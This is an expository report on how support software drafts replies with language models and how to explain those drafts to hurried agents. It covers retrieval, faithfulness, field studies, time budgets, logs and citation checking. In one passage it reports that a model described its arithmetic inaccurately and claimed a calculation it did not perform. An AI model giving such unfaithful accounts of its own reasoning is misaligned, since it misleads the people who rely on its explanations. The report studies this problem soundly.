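# Real-time explanations of AI-drafted replies for customer support agents

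## How AI drafts reach support agents and what counts as an explanation

Customer support agents answer a company's customers by chat, email or phone. Many now use a language model, a program that generates text, to draft replies while the customer waits. The support agent reads each draft, then sends, edits or discards it. *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (Howell, Christian and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version at LivePerson, a chat software vendor whose older tool offered canned replies. Support agents there often handled several conversations at once while consulting account records and company policies, which left little time to judge any one draft.

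An explanation, in this setting, is information that the software displays beside a draft to help the support agent judge it, such as the title of a help article or a sentence of reasons. An invented case shows why that is harder than it sounds. A customer asks an online store to take back a pair of headphones. The parcel arrived 20 days ago and the customer has opened the box. The store's software searches its help articles and finds three passages:

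- Passage A: customers may return unused items within 30 days.
- Passage B: customers may return opened audio products within 14 days.
- Passage C: how long deliveries take.

The model's draft offers a full refund "within 30 days" and cites passage A. The offer is wrong because passage B, which covers opened headphones, sets a 14-day limit that passed six days ago. But a hurried support agent would see little wrong with it, because the 30-day rule exists, the citation leads to a real article, and only 20 days have passed.

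### From the customer's message to the screen

Drafting tools commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a knowledge base and giving the model the passages found along with the customer's question. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes a basic version in which a separate program converts the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then fetches the chunks of text with the most similar vectors, without using the language model, and inserts them into the model's input.

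AWS's *Customize Amazon Q in Connect* describes how one commercial call-center assistant drafts an answer in several steps. A model first suggests what the customer might want, and the support agent picks one of these intents. A second call to the model turns the conversation into a search query, which the software uses to fetch excerpts from the knowledge base. A third call uses the query and excerpts to write the answer.

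Each of these steps could produce the headphones error. The conversation variable holds at most the three most recent turns. If the customer mentioned the opened box before then, the query may leave it out, and the model that writes the answer may never receive that fact. AWS also provides a sample prompt that instructs the model to pick the most relevant document and answer from that one alone. If the model picked passage A, it would have to ignore passage B. The model could also have had every fact it needed and still written "30". The draft and its citation would look the same in all these cases.

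Drafting tools also use input other than passages. Auto assist, the drafting tool in Zendesk's help-desk software, takes in the ticket's public comments and internal notes, according to Zendesk's *About auto assist*. It draws mainly on relevant help articles and on procedures, which are a company's written instructions for handling particular requests. If it finds neither, it uses similar solved tickets. Google Cloud's *Generative knowledge assist* lets a company attach data about the customer, such as which device they own.

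*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of model inputs from the bank Nubank, whose system answers customers directly and hands over to staff when its confidence is low. The model receives general instructions, step-by-step routines adapted from staff operating procedures, reply templates, a running record of facts gathered, and descriptions of tools it can call to fetch account data. Ordinary code runs fixed sequences of lookups, and the system adds mandatory compliance checks. In the headphones case, such a lookup would supply the delivery date, but the fact that the box is open would appear only in the customer's message.

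How long this takes depends on how much the model searches. In *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, Bako, Min and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built at Airbnb that writes step-by-step guidance for support staff. Its model runs about five searches per case and can search again when it detects a gap. The tool takes about 90 seconds, compared with 8 to 9 seconds for Airbnb's production assistant.

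In one of its modes, Zendesk shows a draft only if its confidence score passes a threshold. The score depends partly on whether the draft relies on retrieved knowledge, answers the customer's issue precisely and avoids unsupported information. The headphones draft appears to have most of these qualities. According to Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, the draft appears in the box where the support agent would otherwise type, with options to approve, edit or dismiss it. Hovering over an information icon shows a "rationale" for the suggestion and sometimes the titles of its sources, which the agent can click to open. Approved replies go out under the support agent's name.

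Zendesk (2025) announced the recent addition of source titles in November 2025. The software lists procedures, public help articles and similar solved tickets, but it can also draw on other sources that it never lists. Support agents need permission to see a source, while the tool can use any restricted articles that an administrator has opened to it. A support agent can therefore receive a draft based on an article she cannot open.

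Other vendors show slightly different information. Cisco places the customer's latest question beside each suggestion, along with a Source button that opens a snippet or citation from the article. It also tells support agents to verify the text before they use it. In the headphones example, whether the agent sees a title or a snippet could matter, since a title such as "Returns" would reassure the agent, while a snippet of passage A would at least contain the word "unused".

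### What the model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts all the text so far, including any of the draft it has already written, into long lists of numbers. It then combines these numbers, one layer at a time, with its weights, the fixed values set by training. The intermediate results are the model's internal activity. The final result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

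Suppose the draft has got as far as "You can return them within". The model might give "30" a probability of 0.70 and "14" a probability of 0.25 (these numbers are invented). The software picks "30" and the sentence continues. The probability of a whole draft is the product of such steps:

P(draft) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(token N, given all earlier tokens)

where every factor also depends on the input.

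This procedure does not record reasons. Passages A and B, the word "headphones", and the return policies in the model's training data may all have shifted the numbers behind that 0.70, but the computation keeps no entry such as "30, because of passage A". The model has no field for reasons comparable to the delivery date field in the store's order system. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that a model performs billions of computations for each word and acknowledges that developers do not understand how models do most of what they do.

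Asking the model afterwards does not get around this. Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its exact last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It may have learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but to compute them in some other way. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, state more generally that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. That text can influence the answer, but it is also output, and Anthropic found a case in which the model claimed to have done a calculation but the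 researchers could find no trace of it.

Researchers can sometimes find what caused a model's answer even though the model stores no reasons for it. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Anthropic's researchers found activity representing Texas and replaced it with activity representing California, which changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This kind of analysis takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words.

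### Three meanings of "why this answer?"

A support agent who wonders why the draft offers a refund may want to know what justifies the refund. The answer depends on the store's policy and the customer's order, so an experienced colleague could give it without knowing anything about the model. For the headphones, nothing justifies a refund, because passage B rules it out.

An answer can also be right even when the evidence shown with it is not enough to support it. When Bako and colleagues tested their Airbnb tool on 132 real cases, a second model rated its guidance equivalent to staff-approved guidance in 131 of them (99.2%). The tool also quotes its evidence word for word, but the quotations were enough to reconstruct the correct procedure in only 110 cases (83.3%). The researchers attribute the gap mostly to text missing from the knowledge base. They also acknowledge that some of the matching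 guidance may have been generic good advice that depended little on the particular case.

The support agent may instead want to know what the system looked up. An ordinary log can record this exactly, for example that the search returned passages A, B and C. Gupta and colleagues log the inputs and outputs of every tool call. But the model may have composed a citation that appears in a draft, as ServiceNow's *Citations in Now Assist AI agents* acknowledges for its own product, so the citation is part of the output that needs explaining.

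The remaining meaning of "explanation" is what caused the model to write the draft. Finding the cause requires knowing how the draft would have changed with different inputs, such as whether it would still promise 30 days if passage A were missing or if the customer had said more clearly that the box was open. Neither the policy nor the search log contains this information.

A product can show a rationale without answering this last question. Paul30 (2026), in *Auto Assist*, a feature request on Zendesk's user forum, reported that the tool had confused a shipping tag with eligibility for warranty service. The pop-up headed "Why this suggestion was generated" gave a useful summary but did not identify the tag as the cause of the error. Finding it took more than six hours and over 30 test tickets. This is one account from a user who was testing procedures, with no customer waiting, but it shows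 how much work the missing answer can create for people who have to repair such a system.

### Post-hoc, faithful and plausible

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what other information the model can give its user. A post-hoc explanation accounts for an output but is produced after it, or separately from the computation that made it. It can still be true and useful. In Lipton's example, a diagnostic model can inform a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, without revealing how it works. A help article shown beside a draft can inform a support agent in the same way.

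Explanations can also be judged by their plausibility and faithfulness, and neither property guarantees the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to its output.

The rationale "The customer is within the 30-day return period (passage A)" is plausible but could be unfaithful. If an engineer deletes passage A from the input, runs the model many times, and the draft still gives 30 days, then passage A probably did not produce that figure, and the rationale would be unfaithful. The model may have reproduced a return period common in its training data. The engineer needs many runs because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, identical inputs can yield different outputs, and small changes in wording or punctuation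 can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation being tested.

An explanation can also be faithful but useless. A support agent could do nothing with a correct list of the several thousand internal values that raised the probability of "30", even though those values are real causes. A shorter explanation, such as "the words 'return' and 'headphones' influenced this draft", could also be true without helping the agent correct the error.

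Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision depends on how the model reasoned. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They add that readers cannot detect the problem by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A support agent who finds a rationale convincing has therefore judged only its plausibility.

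Better user decisions do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights showed what had influenced the model's answer.

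Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are in tension. If the screen showed passage B with the delivery date, the support agent could safely reject the refund, whatever the model had computed. An explanation needs to be faithful when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about the model itself, for example that rewriting passage A would stop the error.

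Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will ever be strictly faithful, and recommend asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. There is still no settled way to measure this. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

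### What access to the model allows

A company's access to the model determines which of these questions it can answer. With text-only access, it sees only the input and output, but it can still log the passages, ask the model for reasons, or change the input and run the model again. It can also check quotations. In the Airbnb tool of Bako and colleagues, ordinary code rejects any quotation that does not match the cited article word for word. This check guarantees that the quoted text exists, and a quotation from passage A would pass it. Customers of a finished product may have less access, because the vendor assembles the input. Paul30 could rerun the model only by creating new tickets.

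Token probabilities can show a passage's influence even when the draft's text does not change. Suppose that deleting passage A lowers the probability of "30" from 0.70 to 0.50 and raises that of "14" to 0.45. Software that always picks the most likely token would still write "30", but the shift in probabilities shows that the passage had an influence. Token probabilities can also be combined into a score for a whole draft. Howell and colleagues used perplexity, P(draft) raised to the power −1/N, which is low when the model gave its own tokens high probabilities. Across drafts from several models, support agents were more willing to use those with low perplexity, though the link was not statistically significant within any single model's output. In 2023, Howell and colleagues could not get probabilities for the whole vocabulary through OpenAI's or Cohere's interfaces.

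Full access means having a model's weights and being able to read and alter its internal activity. The model's developer has this access, as does anyone who runs a model with published weights. Experiments like the swap of Texas for California require it. Even with full access, a readable explanation may not be faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) examines a method that translates internal activity into English and tests the description by having a second model reconstruct the activity from it. A description passes if it contains enough information to identify the activity, even if it is wrong about what that activity does. The test also does not require the description to be readable, so the method's developers had to add a separate penalty to keep the text in fluent English.

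## Deciding what the explanation is for and how long it may take

A support agent with a draft on her screen can send it, edit it, discard it and write her own reply, or escalate the case to a supervisor or specialist. An explanation is useful if it leads her to a better choice than she would have made without it, and each choice depends on different information.

### What would change each choice

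A hurried support agent will probably send a draft that reads well. A fact that conflicts with the draft should stop her. In the headphones case, the 14-day limit in passage B and the delivery date both conflict with it. A second help article confirming the 30-day rule would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

To edit a draft, the agent needs to know which words are wrong and what else has to change when she corrects them. She has to remove the refund offer, because 20 days have passed and the customer can no longer have a refund. Changing "30" to "14" would make the sentence match the store's policy but leave the offer in place.

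Discarding a draft makes sense when it rests on the wrong facts, so it helps the agent to know what information the model received. If the search query left out the opened box, the model answered a different question from the customer's, and writing a new reply may be quicker than fixing the draft.

Whether a support agent should escalate often depends on what the passages leave out. Suppose the customer adds that the headphones arrived broken. None of the three passages covers faulty goods, so the screen would help most by showing that the search found no rule about them. The agent would then know that she needs someone with the authority to decide.

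*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on when people should step in, though it studies a different arrangement, in which an AI system answers customers itself and staff supervise. It reports a randomized experiment with 647 service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Service quality held up when the software passed on a chat because the AI system couldn't solve the problem. Human help was less effective when the software did so because the customer was already frustrated, and workers then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Takeovers that workers started on their own judgment went better. The experiment did not randomize the type of takeover, so the frustrated customers may also have had harder problems. Still, the results suggest that a reason to escalate is more useful early in a chat than late.

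Most of this information concerns the policy, the order and the search. What caused the model to write "30" matters more to the person who maintains the help articles than to a support agent in the middle of a chat.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, put the idea of a useful explanation into mathematical form. They describe a decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and a payoff for each pairing of action and state. The value of a piece of information is then a difference between two expected payoffs:

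value = (expected payoff of choosing the best action after seeing the information) − (expected payoff of the best single action without it)

Suppose that 90% of drafts are right (all the numbers in this example are invented). Sending a right draft earns 1 point, sending a wrong one loses 5, and writing a reply by hand earns 0.6, because the reply is correct but slow. Sending every draft earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points on average, which is less than the 0.6 from writing every reply by hand. An agent who always knew which drafts were wrong would rewrite only those and earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. Perfect information about errors is therefore worth 0.96 − 0.6 = 0.36 points per draft to an agent who would otherwise write everything by hand. No explanation can raise the average above 0.96 for an agent choosing between sending and rewriting.

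Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from the model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. With unlimited time, the support agent could read all three passages, the order record and the customer's messages, and work out that the refund is wrong. An explanation can help her only because she lacks the time or overlooks passage B. The proof assumes that she can see everything the model saw. If she has no permission to open an article, a quotation from it could give her new information. Only a trial can show whether real people decide better with explanations, and Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations brought no significant improvement.

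### Novices and experts

How much an explanation could help also depends on what the support agent would have noticed without it. With the same payoffs, suppose a novice catches two in ten wrong drafts, an expert catches eight, and neither rejects a right one. The novice would average 0.512 points, which is 0.448 below the ceiling. The expert would average 0.848, which is 0.112 below it, a quarter of the novice's gap. But the expert would spend about as long reading explanations as the novice.

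Several field studies have compared customer support staff with and without AI suggestions to measure who gains from them. None tested whether explaining a suggestion helps, so they can show only where explanations might be needed.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, as a business software company introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant suggested replies and linked to internal technical documents. Agents with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more and had small declines in resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The document links come close to explanations,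 but everyone with access received both the links and the suggested replies, so the results cannot separate their effects.

On average, support agents followed 38% of the suggestions. Those who followed more at the start also gained more, though they may have differed in other ways. Experienced staff were more sceptical at first, but within five months they followed as many suggestions as the others. The most skilled staff also followed more suggestions over time, even though the suggestions helped them little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have come to rely on the assistant too much.

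A person can be an expert on one topic and a novice on another. In the same study, the assistant shortened chats by 15% for the problems each agent had met least often, and by 10% for those they had met most often. Sorting agents only by years of service would not account for this difference. Someone who has handled returns for years may need only "box opened, delivered 20 days ago" to see the problem with the headphones draft. A colleague who normally answers billing questions also needs the rule that opened audio products have a shorter limit.

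Novices may also learn from what they are shown. Support agents who had used the assistant for some months still finished chats faster during its outages than they had before they received it. The estimates are noisy, and the gain appeared among those who had followed suggestions closely from the start. If people pick up good habits from suggestions, they could also pick up errors. A new employee who sends the headphones draft without comment may conclude that the 30-day rule covers opened goods.

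Another year-long experiment, with 138 support agents, supports the same conclusion. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, AI suggestions cut response times by 22% overall, and by an estimated 70% for a hypothetical agent on her first day.

### How staff use drafts under pressure

The most detailed figures on live chat come from an earlier experiment at Alibaba. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support agents on Taobao, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly gave 2,895 of them an AI assistant for four weeks from January 23, 2024, while the other 3,045 worked without it. The assistant showed a short diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. The agent could send the text with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it.

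Support agents used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats, sending it unedited in 17.1% and editing it in 4.4%. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues point out that the company's procedures still determined which solutions agents could offer.

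Some agents' results differed greatly from the average. Ratings rose by 0.81 points for the 20% of support agents with the lowest customer ratings before the experiment, but fell by 0.28 points for the 20% with the highest. The share of the top group's customers who came back within three days also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

The researchers think that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well for the top fifth of agents. Using it increased the time these agents spent away in other chats by an estimated 27%, though this estimate is statistically weak, and it slowed their replies in the later stages of a chat. The evidence does not favour overreliance as the cause of the decline, since the top fifth used suggestions in 18.3% of chats, compared with 39.3% for the bottom fifth. Better explanations would not obviously fix the disruption, and long ones could make it worse.

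Ni and colleagues also checked whether staff could tell good suggestions from bad. Staff used 22.8% of suggestions when the problem type matched the one they recorded at the end of the chat, and 19.1% when it did not. The small gap suggests that staff could use some help judging suggestions. But the researchers identified problem types by keywords, such as "refund" or "exchange", which is a crude test. The headphones draft would count as a match because both the draft and the customer's request concern a refund.

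In a survey five months later, 66.9% of 834 respondents said they tended to follow the assistant in busy periods, and 8.8% said they did so when work was light. If these answers are accurate, they relied on it most when they had the least time to check it. But in the experiment's logs, use was slightly lower when a support agent had more chats open.

Interviews help explain why staff might rather send or ignore a suggestion than edit it. For *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), Qin, Liu and colleagues spent a week at a Chinese power company's call center and interviewed 13 of its staff. The center's AI assistant transcribed calls, labelled customers' emotions and filled in forms. One team leader said she might have finished sooner by typing the text herself than by trimming what the assistant generated.

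Qin and colleagues describe three new burdens. Staff had to learn to work around the assistant's mistakes, such as phone numbers that arrived in pieces, and to rewrite wordy summaries in the company's standard terms. Redundant text also frustrated them under pressure because it hid what they needed. They largely ignored the emotion labels, which marked normal volume as anger. These are the views of 13 people at one site, but similar complaints could easily apply to explanations. Support agents would have to translate a rationale written in the model's vocabulary, and they would soon stop reading warnings that are often wrong.

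### A reading budget for live chat

The Alibaba data allow a rough estimate of how long an explanation can take. On average, support agents spent 284.65 seconds on a chat, excluding time spent writing to other customers, and sent 11.69 messages. That gives about 24 seconds per message.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combines 190 studies and estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute. At that speed, a 60-word draft takes 15 seconds to read. The remaining 9 seconds are enough for about 36 words of explanation.

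The answer depends on reading speed and the length of the draft. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, according to Brysbaert. The table gives the number of words left for an explanation, rounded down.

| Length of draft | 175 words per minute | 238 words per minute | 300 words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 41 | 66 | 91 |
| 60 words | 11 | 36 | 61 |
| 90 words | none | 6 | 31 |

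Many support agents work in a second language, which people read more slowly than their first. The estimate also combines timings from Chinese chats with a reading speed for English, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Even so, 36 words is an upper limit for an average message. Ni and colleagues calculated active time from when support agents sent messages, so it includes looking up orders and waiting for the customer to answer as well as reading. It also includes typing, which took 105 seconds per chat. Without typing, about 15 seconds remain per message, only enough to read the 60-word draft. Sending drafts might save some typing, but the experiment found no detectable change in typing time.

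The support agents in the experiment also took less time to decide than the budget allows. Their recorded decision time on suggestions averaged between 6 and 8 seconds, enough to read 24 to 31 words. Alibaba's suggestions were short, but an agent who decided that quickly on a 60-word draft would be skimming, and might notice "30 days" and "refund" without checking whether the rule applied.

Handling several chats at once limits the time further. The support agents had an average of 2.68 chats open when a new one began, and a chat lasted 466 seconds. An agent who kept that many open all day would have to finish one every 174 seconds, which again comes to about 15 seconds per message. She also has to remember which customer she is dealing with each time she returns to a chat. A short line of case facts beside the draft, such as "headphones, opened, delivered 20 days ago", could save her from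 rereading the conversation.

But the agent can spend more time on some replies than on others. A greeting needs no explanation, so she can use the seconds saved to check the one message that promises a refund. Customers do not always want a fast reply, either. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that customers who had just come from an unhelpful chatbot suspected that a very fast human reply was also automated, and that slower replies improved their mood.

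The explanation can be short. For example, a support agent can read the eight words "Opened audio: 14 days. Delivered 20 days ago." in about two seconds. They contain both facts that rule out the refund, but the agent still has to compare them with the draft.

Email allows more time than chat because no customer is waiting live for the reply, so the time available depends on the workload. If a company expects a support agent to answer 12 emails an hour (an invented figure), each gets five minutes. Reading a 150-word draft takes 38 seconds, and the agent can use some of the remaining time to open the policy. Phone calls are harder than chat because the agent has to listen while reading. *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026) reports a similar difficulty among interviewers who received live AI suggestions. They valued seeing the reasoning but struggled to take it in while listening and responding.

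### When the computer can do the work

The software also has limited time to prepare an explanation. It can do so before the draft appears, while the support agent reads the draft, or when she asks for one.

Work done before the draft appears must be quick so that it doesn't keep the agent and customer waiting. Some information takes almost no time to get because the system already has it, including the passages from the search and the delivery date. Ordinary code can subtract that date from today's to get 20 days. A system with access to token probabilities can record them as the model writes, without running the model again. Other checks can also run during the writing, since the search has already finished by then. Email allows much more time, because the software can prepare both the draft and the explanation while the message waits in the queue.

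Once the draft is on the screen, the software has at most 15 seconds, the time careful reading takes, and perhaps only 6 to 8 seconds, as in the Alibaba decisions. A warning that arrives after the support agent has sent the reply cannot help with that reply. Suppose that the software tests each passage by removing it and running the model again, and that each run takes 4 seconds (another invented figure). Testing the three passages in the headphones case would take 12 seconds in sequence or 4 seconds in parallel. Repeating each test 20 times, to allow for variation in the model's output, would require 60 runs. Running them in parallel would save time but use the same amount of computation.

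The software has some extra time when support agents handle several chats at once. The Alibaba support agents spent an average of 181 seconds per chat with other customers. If a customer writes during that time, the software can draft a reply and check it before the support agent returns.

Explanations on request can take longer, because the support agent has chosen to wait. The Airbnb tool by Bako and colleagues needs 90 seconds, which might be acceptable for a difficult case, especially by email. But people ask for an explanation when they already suspect a problem, and the headphones draft gives a hurried support agent little reason to suspect one. If passage B appears only after a click, she may well never see it. The software therefore has to show the conflict at the same time as the draft or very soon after, but can leave the full policy text and the search record behind a button.

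Some analyses are too slow even for that, such as Paul30's search through test tickets or Anthropic's tracing of a model's internal activity. They finish after the customer has left the chat, but the results can still help the people who maintain the articles, the instructions or the model.

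## Showing the sources and records behind a draft

The software's records can explain part of a draft. They show which searches the system ran, which order it looked up and which business rules matched, so nobody has to infer these facts from the model's behaviour.

### What a log can report exactly

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers customers of a financial platform and hands unresolved conversations to support agents. For each message, a language model classifies the request and rewrites it as a search query. The software then searches the help articles while checking permitted fields from the customer's records against business rules. In a second call, the model selects an article, asks the customer for more information or proposes a handover. For each request, the system logs the classification, the rules that matched, the search scores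 and a rationale for the final choice.

A business rule in this system fires only if all its conditions hold. The headphones store could write one with three conditions: the product is audio equipment, the customer has opened the box, and more than 14 days have passed since delivery. All three hold here, so the log would show that the rule fired and which values it used. But a model would have to determine from the customer's message whether the box had been opened, and the log would record the model's answer even if it were wrong.

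When a rule matches in Wu and colleagues' system, the software adds the match to the list of candidates, ahead of the help articles. The model then chooses from the list. Each candidate has an identifier and a record of the search method or rule that produced it, any ranking scores and the actions it permits.

The log can also explain exactly why one article ranks above another. The system runs one search by keywords and two by similarity of meaning, comparing the query with article titles and with article descriptions. It combines the three rankings in a single score:

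score = 1.05 / (40 + keyword rank) + 0.85 / (40 + title rank) + 1.00 / (40 + description rank)

Suppose passage A ranks first, second and first in these searches, and passage B ranks third, first and second. Passage A then scores 1.05/41 + 0.85/42 + 1.00/41 = 0.0702, and passage B scores 0.0690. These scores alone determine their order at this stage. Another model, called a reranker, then rescores the best 50 articles. The log keeps the reranker's scores too, but a neural network produces them, and they can't be explained with simple arithmetic like this.

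Records like these help engineers find where an error arose. Wu and colleagues tested the system on 309 questions with known correct articles. The final model received 20 articles per question, and the correct one was among them in 95.2% of cases. The model selected the correct article in 81.2% of cases, so in roughly 14% it had the right article in its input but chose something else. Similarly, the headphones draft follows passage A although the search also returned passage B.

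When the system hands over a conversation, the support agent sees the customer's question, the system's attempted reply, the articles it found and the rule evidence. She can mark the correct article or report a misleading rule. Wu and colleagues did not test whether this panel improves her decisions, and they have not yet comprehensively measured how accurately the rules fire. After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of the system's sessions correct, compared with 79.0% for an older system. But the two samples of 1,508 sessions came through different entry points, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of showing evidence.

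### Where the log stops

In the headphones example, the log would look the same whether the model misapplied passage B or passage B had almost no effect on the draft. The log faithfully explains what the system did around the model, but it doesn't show how the model used the text it received.

The model writes the rationale that Wu and colleagues store, so the log proves only that the model produced those words.

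*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what AI systems do, also distinguishes between information that influences an output and information that supports it. For example, a false entry in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting it. Conversely, passage B supports refusing the refund whether or not it influenced the draft. Listing passages under the heading "Based on" therefore claims more than a search log can establish, while "Articles found" would be accurate.

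### How a draft gets its citations

A citation is narrower than a log because it ties one sentence to one or more passages. The software can obtain citations in two main ways.

The model can write citations as it drafts, following an instruction to end each sentence with a marker such as [A]. It generates the marker token by token, as it does the sentence. Alternatively, a separate step can add citations after the model has written the draft, by searching for a passage that fits each sentence. That step could attach passage A to "You can return them within 30 days" without any information about how the model produced the sentence.

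*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared adding citations during drafting with adding them afterwards on four datasets, mostly using a model with 8 billion parameters. Human reviewers found every claim properly supported in 78% of the outputs with citations added afterwards and in 69% of those with citations added during drafting. Both approaches often cited sources that were invented or outside the reference collection, in 37% and 41% of cases. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during drafting was 94% accurate but included only 27% of the reference citations, while citing afterwards was 75% accurate and included 74% of them. The comparison also involved different search and training methods, so timing alone may not explain the differences.

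Adding citations after the answer is written has a disadvantage that these scores don't measure. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design, because the step that chooses them is independent of the step that wrote the answer. Such a citation names a passage the model used only by coincidence.

Citations written during drafting may be faithful, but they are often incomplete when an answer needs several passages. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave 18 models about 20 documents per question and scored citations only when the answer was correct. When one document contained the answer, nearly all models with more than 3 billion parameters cited it almost every time. When the answer required a chain of two to four documents, the best model tested, GPT-5.2, cited 87.0% of the necessary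 ones, and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54.3%. A correct reply about the headphones needs two sources, passage B and the delivery date, and the draft might cite only one of them.

### Checking whether a passage supports a sentence

Companies can't have people check every citation before a draft appears, so they use a second model to do it. For example, the scorer described in *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry to a fact-checking competition, gives a small language model each sentence that has a citation, along with the text of the cited source, and asks whether the source supports the sentence, yes or no. The score is the share of "yes" answers. Other checkers use a classifier trained to decide whether one text follows from another.

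Such checkers are useful but far from reliable. *GANDR* (2026) compares a checker for legal answers with two law-trained annotators. The annotators agreed with 80.2% of its warnings, and it caught 87.5% of the claims that they questioned. The true share could be lower, because the annotators could not count claims that the checker had failed to extract. The checker also had difficulty with statements that something does not exist. Support replies contain many of these, such as "there is no restocking fee", and a help article may never mention the fee.

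A checker can accept a citation because the topic looks right. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), researchers replaced correct page references in legal texts with wrong ones. GPT-5 accepted a page about casino competition in Atlantic City as the source of a quotation on how courts should read statements in context, and attributed an invented sentence to that page. Checkers can also be too strict. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), GPT-6.1-sol marked down one citation because the source only implied a detail, while the human annotators accepted it. Eight models split three to five on the same citation.

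Even a checker that made neither mistake would have difficulty with the headphones draft. Suppose it receives the sentence "You can return your headphones within 30 days" and passage A. Headphones are items, the period matches, and nothing in the sentence indicates that the box is open, so "yes" is a defensible answer. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026), a set of guidelines and test cases for such errors, would classify this as a problem of scope, in which a claim extends a source about a limited group, here unused items, to a wider one. A checker could detect the problem only if it also received the customer's message, and even then it might accept the sentence, since someone can open a box without using the headphones. Only passage B removes the doubt, and a checker that compares each sentence with its own citation never receives it.

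### The Airbnb pilot

Another way to evaluate citations is to compare them with the sources experienced staff would choose. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, did this in a pilot at Airbnb with 40 support agents and more than 5,000 customer cases. The agents worked in a messaging channel where replies were due within hours. For each case, the agents compared two drafts, recorded whether they would use one and why, rated the sources the model had received, and added any it lacked. Airbnb used these judgments to retrain the search and the drafting model.

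Zhao and colleagues measured what they call citation correctness by the overlap between two lists. M is the set of sources the model cited, and H is the set that people chose:

citation score = (number of sources in both M and H) / (number of different sources in M and H together)

If the model cites sources a and b, and the support agent chooses a, c and d, the two lists have one source in common out of four in total, so the score is 1/4 = 0.25. The headphones draft cites only A, so it would score 0 if the support agent chose only B.

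Retraining raised the average score from 0.097 to 0.134, while retraining on judgments collected outside live work raised it only to 0.112. These scores are low on a scale that runs to 1. Two lists of four sources with one in common would score 1/7, or about 0.14. Yet the score for factual accuracy and adherence to policy was 0.851 before the retraining and 0.882 after. Most replies were therefore acceptable, even though their sources differed greatly from those staff would have picked.

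Several Airbnb articles may contain the same rule, and the formula penalizes a model that cites one of them when the support agent chose another. It also gives a lower score whenever one list is longer than the other. The low overlap therefore does not mean that 87% of the citations were wrong. Some of the improvement must have come from the retrained search, which raised the share of relevant documents among the top eight from 35.7% to 41.0%, rather than from better citing.

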